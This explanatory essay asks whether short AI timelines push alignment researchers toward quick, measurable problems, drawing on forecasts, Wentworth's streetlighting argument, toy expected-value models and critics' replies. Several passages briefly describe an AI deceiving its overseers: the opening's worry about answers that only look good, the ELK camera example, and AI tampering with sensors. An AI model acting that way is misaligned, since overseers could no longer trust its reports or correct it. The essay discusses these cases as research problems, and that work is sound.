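# Do short AI timelines push alignment researchers toward quick, measurable problems?

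## What does the claim say?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may one day exceed human ability. Much of this work concerns the language models behind today's chatbots, but the field began with a worry about later systems. An AI more capable than its overseers might give answers that look good to them while it works toward something else, and they might find out too late to correct it.

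Researchers disagree about how much time remains to work on alignment and how to use it. Some complain that expecting very capable AI within a few years has pushed the field toward problems that give fast, measurable results, leaving almost nobody working on the hardest ones. The usual reply is that research advances through fast feedback from experiments, and that a near deadline makes such feedback more valuable.

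### Timelines in late 2026

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when AI able to do most intellectual work, or to automate AI research, will arrive. A timeline counts as short here if it gives at least a 50% chance of arrival within about five years. The *deadline* is the date after which alignment research can no longer affect the outcome. Nobody knows that date, so people infer it from their timelines. The deadline can differ from the date the AI arrives. For example, it would be earlier if a safety method that exists only on paper when the AI arrives is too late to use.

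Forecasters also mean different events by the word. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the first system with a given capability, the first large effects on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions stop mattering in practice. Only the point of no return is close to a deadline in the sense above. So two people who both predict 2028 may disagree about how much time is left for alignment research.

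The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. An "automated coder" exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once such a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

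Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had been around 2030. But on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

The largest single reason for the revision was a report from METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of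 the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so a good part of the revision depends on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot inspect.

Other forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later, at least before that report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the views of a standing expert panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly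 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring among other things that the AI handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the occupations it covers, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the community's median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was 23 June 2028 in a June 2026 copy of the question list. A later copy gives 3 September 2027 for the same question and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" AI.

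Some of this gap comes from differing definitions, and some is real disagreement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of rapid progress rely on benchmark tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, whereas actual research is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored past forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd's findings are a reason to discount the most distant dates, but they don't settle Naam's question of whether progress on automatically scored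 tasks carries over to messier ones.

Even Zvi, who thinks the shift toward earlier dates is right, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. So a researcher choosing a problem in December 2026 can find serious forecasters with timelines shorter than five years and others with longer ones, and has to plan for a wide range of timelines whichever group seems more convincing.

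### Streetlights, feedback and bottlenecks

A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether the man dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park but is looking under the streetlight because the light is better there.

*Streetlighting* is choosing a problem because it is easy to work on rather than because solving it matters most. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers do this, mainly because of who gets funded and recruited. The debate over this claim uses several similar-sounding terms, so it helps to define them now.

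*Fast feedback* means learning within days or months whether an attempt worked. In research on debate, for example, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A team can pick questions whose answers it already knows, run the debates, and count within weeks how often the judges reach the right answer.

*Legible work* is work whose success funders, reviewers and employers can judge quickly. Suppose a team builds a filter that cuts the share of dangerous requests a chatbot answers from 20% to 2%. A grant officer with no background in machine learning can see that something improved.

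*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) presents a separate idea, the *legible problem*, which is a safety problem that company leaders and policymakers can see is unsolved. A chatbot that gives weapon-making instructions is a very legible problem, because a screenshot is enough to show it to a minister. A less legible problem is whether today's training methods will still work on systems that their overseers cannot check. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree and divides problems into two kinds only to keep the argument simple. Dai argues that solving legible problems may bring forward the release of AI that is unsafe in less visible ways.

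A problem and the work done on it can differ in legibility. A researcher might do very illegible work on a legible problem, such as spending three years on an abstract theory of why chatbots obey harmful requests. Legible work can also address a problem that was illegible until then, as when someone builds a clear demonstration of a failure that no politician had thought about.

A *bottleneck problem* is one that people must solve for advanced AI to be safe, whatever else they solve. People disagree about which problems qualify. One candidate is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows when people have no other way to find out. It is also Wentworth's running example of a hard problem. Suppose an AI guards a building through cameras, and an intruder tapes a photograph of an empty corridor over one lens. The AI may have worked out what happened, but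 its operators see an empty corridor, so ordinary training on what they see would reward the AI for reporting that all is well.

*Slow research* is research expected to take many years, much of it sequential work, before anyone can apply it. The standard example is *agent foundations*, theoretical work on the nature of goals, agency and rational choice that is meant to apply to any advanced AI. For example, proving a theorem about when an agent that rewrites its own code will keep its goals may first require a satisfactory definition of "goal". Ten times as many researchers might find the definition sooner, but they couldn't prove the theorem until they had it.

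### Hard, slow, and difficult to judge

Being hard, being slow to give feedback, and being impossible for a funder to evaluate are distinct properties of a problem, as ELK illustrates. Many neglected problems have all three, but critics often talk as if all neglected problems do.

Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Alice, who spends a few months on ELK. She comes to understand much better why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she has no traction on it, and moves to another area. ELK is plainly hard, and it is also difficult for a funder to judge, because Alice has no outputs to show and her months of useful failure look much like idleness from outside. But her feedback is fast by the definition above, since she learns within months that her attempt hasn't worked.

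Alice can quickly discover that an idea fails by thinking of a case in which the AI would deceive its operators anyway, but it is harder to confirm that an idea succeeds. Wentworth points out that when an AI can tamper with the sensors its operators rely on, the worst failures may be undetectable, and the usual loop of trying, observing and fixing stops working. A project can therefore give fast feedback on its failures and little or none on its success, so when someone calls a problem slow, one should ask which kind of feedback they mean.

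The other combinations exist too, so how much work a task takes is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Repeating one simple honesty test on every major model for five years is easy to do and judge, but slow. Long, demanding software projects can still give quick, clear feedback. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the tasks that AI completes half the time now seem to be around 20 times longer, measured by how long a person would need, on a class of easily and cheaply checked software tasks than on METR's task suite.

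A near deadline is a direct reason to avoid slow work, but it is no reason to avoid a hard problem that might be solved in a year, or a project that only a specialist can evaluate. If alignment researchers avoid those as well, either something besides the deadline is influencing them, or their sense of urgency makes them avoid more than the deadline justifies.

### Three claims in one

The complaint that opened this section combines three claims: alignment researchers work mostly on problems with fast, measurable results, short timelines caused this, and it is a mistake. A person can accept any one of these without the next. Short timelines might be why the field does mostly quick work, and that might be the right response to them. The field might also be badly wrong to do quick work but do it for reasons unrelated to timelines, such as one-year grants. In that case, persuading everybody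 that AI is 20 years away would change very little.

Wentworth's post shows how separable the parts of the claim are. He assumes that researchers favor easy problems and links to arguments for this elsewhere. He clearly believes these are the wrong problems, though he says his account of how funding selects for easy work would hold even if they were the right ones. Short timelines are not among his main causes.

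The description is the easiest to test. One would sort projects by how soon they give feedback, then count the people or money behind each kind. A large majority in quick work would support the claim, and a substantial full-time staff on slow research would count against it. Counting papers would mislead, because a team that publishes four papers a year would look 16 times as big as an equally large team that publishes one every four years. Percentages can also mislead. If a field grows from 100 people with 30 on slow research to 1,000 people with 100 on slow research, the slow share falls from 30% to 10%, but the number of people on slow problems more than triples. Finding that most work is quick therefore wouldn't show that nobody is working on the hard part, which needs a separate count.

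It also matters which fields we compare alignment with. One reviewer of Wentworth's post repeats a point from its comments that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, though a few people do good work anyway. If other young sciences have the same proportions of good and poor work, the description may be true but not peculiar to alignment.

The causal claim needs evidence about change over time. The best evidence would be that researchers whose median timeline estimates moved earlier then switched to quicker projects, while comparable colleagues whose estimates stayed the same did not. Researchers' own statements that they switched because of timelines are weaker evidence, since people don't always know why they changed course and a lack of time is a respectable reason to give. The claim would lose support if the move to quick work came before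 timelines shortened, or if researchers with long timelines chose the same projects as everyone else. Any shift could also have other explanations. Researchers can now experiment on capable language models, which earlier theorists lacked, and employers and funders have their own reasons to like visible results. The work may even affect the timelines, if people who spend their days with the newest models come to expect faster progress.

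The November revisions can help test the claim because we know when they happened. Some people shortened their timelines by years within a few weeks, while others, including Zvi, say the evidence had been there for months. If timelines drive the choice of problem, the first group should now start quicker projects than before, and the second group should change less.

The verdict is the hardest part to assess, because it compares the actual field with a hypothetical one. Calling the present allocation a mistake means that moving some people from quick to slow work would have lowered the risk more, judged by what they could have known when they chose. Three things would support that: a bottleneck problem that quick work does not reach, slow research on it that could finish before the deadline or be useful half-finished, and people able to make progress on it. Evidence against would include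 quick projects that turn out to be steps toward the bottleneck problems, or slow programmes that have produced nothing usable despite able people and years of funding. The same reviewer of Wentworth's post grants that streetlighting is sometimes a problem but holds that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress an extra person can be expected to make. On that view, the drunk man should search under the light if he might have dropped his keys in either place and has no chance of finding them in the dark.

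## When does a short deadline justify choosing quicker problems?

A deadline lowers the value of slow research because the results may come too late to use, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing the quickest project. A slow project that would achieve far more may still be the better choice, even with only a modest chance of finishing in time. How near the deadline must be before the quick project is better depends on a few other quantities, such as how much more the slow one would achieve, and people who argue about timelines often disagree about those.

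### Two projects and a deadline

Suppose a project takes *d* years and succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *v* if it comes before the deadline and nothing if it comes after. The expected value of the project is

*p* × *v* × *S*(*d*),

where *S*(*d*) is the probability that the deadline has not passed by year *d*. A convenient formula is *S*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*m*), where *m* is the median number of years to the deadline. If *m* is 5, the chance that the deadline is still ahead is 50% after five years and 25% after ten. The formula assumes a constant risk. In every year that begins with the deadline still ahead, the chance that it passes is the same, about 13% when *m* is 5.

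Suppose a quick project takes one year and has a 60% chance of success, with success worth 1. A slow project takes eight years and has a 10% chance of success, with success worth 50. Without a deadline, the quick project has an expected value of 0.6 and the slow one 5.

| Median years to deadline (*m*) | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 3.79 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

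The quick project is worth more than the slow one only when the median, *m*, is below about 2.3 years. At a median of five years, which already counts as short, the slow project is still worth about three times as much.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real projects. The better choice switches from the quick project to the slow one when the median *m* equals the difference in duration divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two *p* × *v* products, here 7 ÷ log₂(5 ÷ 0.6), or about 2.3 years. This result depends heavily on the value of 50 assigned to success on the slow project. If that value were 10, the switch would come at 9.5 years, and at 6 or less the quick project would be better whatever the deadline. At 500, the slow project would be better for any median above 1.1 years. The same proportional error in the slow project's chance of success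 would have the same effect, since the formula uses only the product of *p* and *v*.

Two researchers with identical timelines can rationally choose different projects if one gives the slow project a 10% chance of success and the other gives it 2%. Neither has much evidence for their estimate. I expect this disagreement accounts for a good part of what people present as a dispute about timelines.

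The formula also gives a project no value if the deadline arrives before it is finished. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) rejects this assumption because AI researchers could continue the work later.

### What the quick researcher does next

The comparison favours the slow project because it leaves out the seven years that a researcher who picks the quick one has left over. If she spends them on seven more quick projects, each as promising and as valuable as the first, the eight together are worth 2.7 at a five-year median, against 1.65 for the slow project. The slow project is then worth more only if the median is above roughly 60 years.

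But good quick projects run out. Once one filter stops most of a chatbot's dangerous answers, a second has far fewer left to stop. If each quick project is worth half as much as the one before, the better choice flips at about three years, close to the figure for a single project. The argument for quick work is therefore weaker when there are few new quick problems to work on.

The same thing happens across a whole field. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. The amount an extra person adds is then inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem. If two problems are equally important, but one has 10 people working on it and the other has 1,000, an extra person would add about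 a hundred times as much by joining the smaller group.

With logarithmic returns, the best choice shifts gradually from slow to quick problems as the median shortens, instead of flipping. If the values in the table are the weights of quick and slow work for the whole field, people should be divided in proportion to those weights. That puts 87% of them on slow work at a 20-year median, 76% at five years, 42% at two and 6% at one. On these assumptions, a near deadline can justify moving most people to quick problems, but not everyone.

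Logarithmic returns are a poor model for projects that need a minimum number of people to make progress. One person working on a problem that needs a team of ten may produce nothing, so a field might do better to staff a few slow problems properly and drop the rest.

### A median hides the chance of having more time

With the numbers above, the slow project is better whenever the chance of having eight years is more than 12% of the chance of having one year. Someone who is almost sure of having one year should choose the quick project only if she is at least 88% confident that the deadline will fall within eight years. That is a much stronger belief than having a median under five years.

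Uncertainty about *m* can change the answer even when the overall median stays the same. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance that *m* is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 20. Her overall median is about 2.3 years, and at that median the simple formula rates the two projects equally. But her slow project is worth 0.66 and her quick one 0.44, because the slow project is worth much more in the unlikely case that she has a lot of time. The answer can also shift toward the quick project. A researcher who is certain that the deadline is between four and six years away may have a median of five years, but the slow project is worth nothing to her.

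So a researcher needs the whole probability distribution over deadlines, especially the later dates. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the rate of scientific progress. He treats the arrival of such AI as the deadline for alignment, and he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He advised governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and technical approaches that may need many years. Ord's numbers clearly favor the slow project in the example.

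### Work that extra people cannot speed up

A team facing a short deadline could keep the slow problem and hire more people. If doubling the team cut the slow project from eight years to four, the point at which the quicker problem becomes the better choice would move from 2.3 years to about one. Hiring would cost money, but it might be better than switching to an easier problem.

Whether this works depends on the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the economic reason. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one team. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

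In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares imagines a toy case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if the same change completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research.

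Soares uses the example to argue against research that speeds up AI, but it also applies to choosing problems. If the deadline is 26 years off, the sequential 25-year pieces are urgent and the divisible research can wait. If it is five years off, the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time unless someone finds a shorter route. Researchers can therefore easily cite a problem's sequential nature as a reason either to start now or to give up, depending on which suits their existing project.

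Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out the more general theory. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Ord begins with the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who works on a threat decades ahead may choose the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or something that others would have done anyway. Other things being equal, that favours working later.

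But he also gives several reasons to work early. Changing a movement's direction does more good the sooner it happens. People who train early have more years to use their skills, and early recruiting or investing gives resources more time to grow. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage can't begin until the previous one is finished.

Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He concluded that people should mostly recruit, train and work out priorities before doing specific technical research. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth could be worth ten times as much.

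A near deadline reverses much of that advice. Nearsightedness is less of a problem as it becomes clearer what the actual systems will be like, and recruitment has less time to compound. So Ord's theory strongly supports doing direct technical work when time is short. It gives less guidance on whether that work should be quick or slow, because that depends on serial depth, the part Ord was least certain of. His examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how far ahead deep research has to start.

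### Researchers and funders near a deadline

The analysis so far treats a success as equally valuable whenever the deadline comes. But one person may have more influence if it comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. As Cotton-Barratt puts the argument, only people working now can reduce the risks that arrive early, while many others will get a chance to reduce those that arrive later.

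He compared the value of an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with that of one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years after 2015. The ratio of the two values is the product of three numbers, which he asked a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that work on late AI would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying these makes work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

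In a second model, extra work now also attracts more work later, so a 1% boost to a field remains a 1% boost permanently. In this model, the late case was about 50% more valuable than the early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates are also fragile. Answers for the resources ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first model makes late work about twice as valuable as early work.

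The two-project example can include this kind of influence by counting a success for more if the deadline falls before year eight, when only the quick project has delivered anything. If the median deadline is five years away, such a success would have to count about 4.5 times as much for a single quick project to overtake the slow one. Extra influence of that size is plausible under only some of the answers Cotton-Barratt collected.

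In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, add leverage to this calculation. They define it as the impact one can expect from a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. To decide what to do, a person would multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline. Taylor and MacAskill consider three timelines, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

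Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one is likely to be good. So Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of that future, on a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal outcome is certain. They multiplied the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that those people don't go wrong in working out or combining their values.

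| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged.) The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because a very small group might seize power during a sudden burst of AI progress. The 2045 scenario loses value mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence. MacAskill's numbers are all far lower than Taylor's, mostly because he is much more pessimistic about who will end up in charge, but the two agree that 2035 is best.

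On these estimates, averting a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the two to be equally worthwhile. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers who know the field well and can start at once could reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario, but they doubt that funders could. Overall, they find that work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. Direct work is best aimed at the short end of that range and funding at the long end.

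They present this as a rough note and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. The claim that researchers can reduce risk enough in the short scenario to make up for its lower value is also a judgement, with no calculation behind it. I find the difference between researchers and funders more convincing than the ranking of the years, because it rests on simpler facts.

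A researcher who already has the skills can start tomorrow and can't save this year's labour for 2035, whereas a funder can invest money and spend it later. If the deadline is two years away, people who can do useful work are likely to be in short supply, and Forethought doubts that new projects could spend tens of billions of dollars well that quickly. With ten years, funders can use the same money to train researchers and build organisations. A slower transition may also give funders a long period in which to pay for AI systems that do research under human control, which are much easier to add in large numbers than human researchers.

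Funders can also support many projects at once, whereas a researcher usually has to choose one. So a researcher with a two-year median timeline might be right to take a one-year project, while a funder with the same timeline might be right to pay for someone else's eight-year project. A 22-year-old researcher with that timeline who would need four years of training before she could contribute is in some ways closer to the funder's position.

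Funders can accept Forethought's argument and still spend quickly, because the money can go to research that will take a long time. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who divides money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers and savings. With a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard safety problem, the best schedule spent about 35% of the capital a year during this decade, compared with about 5% or 6% for a median of 2050. They put the actual rate at 3% or less. The model's results depend on their guesses about things like diminishing returns.

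Cook and Corlouer also tested a bet that resembles choosing slow research under short timelines. The funder expects AGI soon, decides that nobody can do much about that case, and saves money for the case in which AGI comes late. This was only occasionally the best plan in their model. It was best only if the chance of success was low now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, some other disaster was unlikely to make the effort pointless, and influence over AI developers either didn't matter much or didn't become much more expensive with time.

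### Wentworth's case that timelines hardly matter

All of this assumes that timelines should affect which problem a researcher picks. Wentworth, who made the streetlighting complaint in 2024, had mostly rejected that assumption two years earlier. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he argues that at any given time it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the current best alignment idea. He suspects it would take under six months and allows the rest for delays.

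If takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability, is further away than that, he thinks researchers should do whatever most improves basic understanding and look for better ideas. He leaves open whether that means theory or experiments. For recruitment and training, the relevant period is about five years, because a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years of study. He says that whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter a great deal for humanity's chances, but it changes almost none of these decisions.

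A commenter called sudo objected that some strategies, such as working out a definition of agency, are unlikely to produce anything without a large investment of time, while others bring small gains along the way. The two-project example has the same structure. Wentworth replied that he mostly disagreed and that this was a crux. He expects important foundational progress to come from subproblems that block many approaches, so solving one helps several approaches immediately. His own work on abstraction began in agent foundations, and he thinks it may also help people build tools for interpreting neural networks. He doubts that foundational work is on the right path if it doesn't address a shared obstacle like this.

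If Wentworth is right about this, the slow project might yield its expected value of 5 in eight equal yearly parts instead of all at the end. The first part would be worth 0.625 before any allowance for the deadline, which is more than the quick project's 0.6, so no deadline could reverse the ranking. His argument therefore depends on how early foundational research becomes useful. Some of it has clearly helped other work before it was complete, but he gives no evidence that this is typical.

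Other commenters thought timelines matter because they help predict what kind of AI to prepare for. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble current ones. Methods for interpreting today's networks might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that design is highly relevant but wanted people to study it directly, because he thought the design determines the date and not the other way round. Adam Jermyn answered that causes can run in both directions. If the world permanently lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would come later, and the delay would give people time to discover designs nobody has thought of yet. I think Jermyn is right, which means that a researcher who learns she has more time also has reason to spend less of it on the details of present systems.

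A commenter called jacob_cannell went further. He noted that others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. He argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the early theory that will shape it must already exist, and it is probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he thought researchers should become engineers. His argument is about influencing the winning design, so it would not apply to a theoretical result that people could add to any system late in its development.

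Zach Stein-Perlman made a narrower objection. He worried that readers would apply a claim about alignment research to other work, such as policy, where people do find timelines useful for setting priorities.

In 2022 Wentworth said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident there would be no takeoff within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028. Anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and expects takeoff soon afterwards, therefore expects it within the period in which Wentworth himself says timelines matter. The forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert falls far outside that period, so by the same argument that expert should keep looking for better ideas.

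## How could urgency push the choice further than the deadline justifies?

The two-project example gives a rough idea of how near a deadline has to be before quicker work is the better choice. Researchers might switch to quick work while the deadline is still much further away, because their choice of problem also depends on what funders pay for, whom employers hire and how long they can tolerate making no progress. Wentworth's 2024 post on streetlighting describes several pressures of this kind. All of them could operate even in a field that expected very capable AI in 2090, but a near deadline could make each one stronger.

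### Why people end up on easier problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Alice, the newcomer who gets nowhere with ELK, has a counterpart called Bob, who spends the same few months on debate and finishes with some toy results he can show people. Alice stops, or carries on until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Bob feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders continue to pay him. His progress is easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer. After many rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are working on easy things, even though nobody has done anything foolish and Alice was right to stop.

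AI companies select among ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam talks to Eliezer, who expects alignment to be very difficult and incompatible with racing, and to Paul, whose view can be loosely read as allowing that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's view the official one, and the version that spreads through the company favours racing more than anything Paul believes. Sam could be sincerely worried about the risks and still do this, if he isn't good at noticing when he is rationalising.

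Wentworth thinks selection doesn't fully explain the drift toward easy problems, because newcomers drift that way before anyone has selected them. His example is Carol, who encounters sensor tampering while working on ELK. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Within seconds she sees no way to start and turns back to something easier. He calls this flinching away, and he thinks the justifications come afterwards. Carol might add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She might say that her work is meant for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

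He blames much of this on recruitment. In his account, most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the skill to see a way into the hardest problems. He thinks that takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the degree, since his own highest degree is an undergraduate one. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. So he would recruit physicists and have them form a community, mostly separate from the existing field, in which colleagues would reward progress on the core problems.

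The evidence for this remedy is thin. Wentworth reports that physicists tend to see where to start right away, and he points to the people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But people at a theory conference haven't given up on theory, so they don't show how the average physicist would do. Wentworth also judges their progress himself. If funders can't tell Alice's useful failure from idleness, they will have the same trouble with the physicists.

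### What a near deadline could add

A funder that expects the deadline within a few years may want to make shorter grants so it can move the money as news arrives. Shorter grants also make selection much harsher. Suppose that work on a hard problem produces something visible in 15% of years and work on an easy one in 70%, and that the funder renews a grant only if it has produced something. With three-year grants, 39% of the researchers on hard problems and 97% of those on easy ones earn a renewal. With one-year grants, a researcher must produce something every year to still be funded after three years, which 0.3% of those on hard problems and 34% of those on easy ones manage. If equal numbers started on each, the share of still-funded researchers who work on easy problems is 72% with three-year grants and 99% with one-year grants.

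Nobody's opinion about which problems matter differs between the two cases. The funder could avoid most of the effect by reading Alice's notes and renewing her grant because of the ideas she had ruled out. That requires time from someone who understands ELK, and a funder in a hurry has less of that time to spare.

Hiring has a similar problem. An employer who wants someone next month will prefer a candidate with published experiments on language models to a physicist with no record in the field, even if the physicist would have done more after two years. Training also becomes less attractive, but here the deadline justifies the change. Under the constant-risk formula, someone who needs five years of study has an 18% chance of finishing before a deadline with a two-year median. Wentworth's preference for people who already have the skills therefore holds up better under short timelines than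 a plan to train undergraduates would.

An AI company that expects its rivals to build very capable AI next year loses more by waiting a month than one that expects the race to last for decades. So it has a stronger motive to believe that safety work can keep pace with its releases, and to hire people who believe the same. It can also reasonably ask its safety team to work on the next model, if that model may be the dangerous one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that request comes from the risk and how much from the release schedule.

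The same ambiguity affects Carol. Of her reasons for avoiding the hard problem, the one about helping near-term AI becomes both more convincing and more likely to be correct as the deadline approaches. If she would go back to the hard problem after learning that she had 15 more years, the deadline was her reason for leaving it, but it probably wasn't if she would find some other reason to stay away.

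Several people might also correct for the same deadline without realizing that the others have done so. With a five-year median, the slow project in the two-project example is worth 1.65 and the quick one 0.52, after one correction for the chance of finishing too late. But the researcher might make that correction when proposing the work, the funder when reading the proposal, and the employer when deciding whom to hire. The slow project would then be worth 0.18 and the quick one 0.40, reversing the ranking. Correcting three times for a five-year median has the same effect as correcting once for a median of one year and eight months.

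These effects could lead a group of people with sensible timelines to choose problems as if the deadline were much nearer, but nobody has measured any of these effects in alignment.

### Replies to Wentworth

Two later reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagree about its worth. One reviewer scored it minus four and said, without giving figures, that Wentworth gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research. If the trainees are stronger than Wentworth says, a lack of skill explains less of the drift to easy problems, and his case for recruiting physicists is weaker. His account of Bob's funding would be unaffected. The reviewer also accepts that AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy, and so agrees with Wentworth about Sam.

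Wentworth and the reviewer who defended choosing tractable problems disagree most about what Alice's failure means. The reviewer thinks it is a good reason to move on. In the two-project example, a problem on which able people make no progress has a low *p*, and they should often leave it. Wentworth would answer that *p* is low for Alice but higher for somebody with better training. Both could be right, in which case Alice should work on something else and the field should look for people who can make progress on the problem, if they exist.

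The other reviewer gave the post a +4 and found its descriptions of streetlighting, recruitment and flinching insightful, but thinks people with well-developed research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming at a solution. On that view, even Wentworth's ideal researcher, who keeps focusing on the hard problem, may be approaching it badly.

The AI researcher Leo Gao made the remark that most work in any field is poor in a comment under the post. He sympathised with the complaint that most mainstream alignment work is streetlighting but rejected the conclusion that the field has gone astray. He compared the field with research on making AI more capable. Language specialists used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that had missed the essence of meaning. They were partly right that the networks were shallow, but wrong to infer that they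 were no progress toward intelligence. Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at a large machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast.

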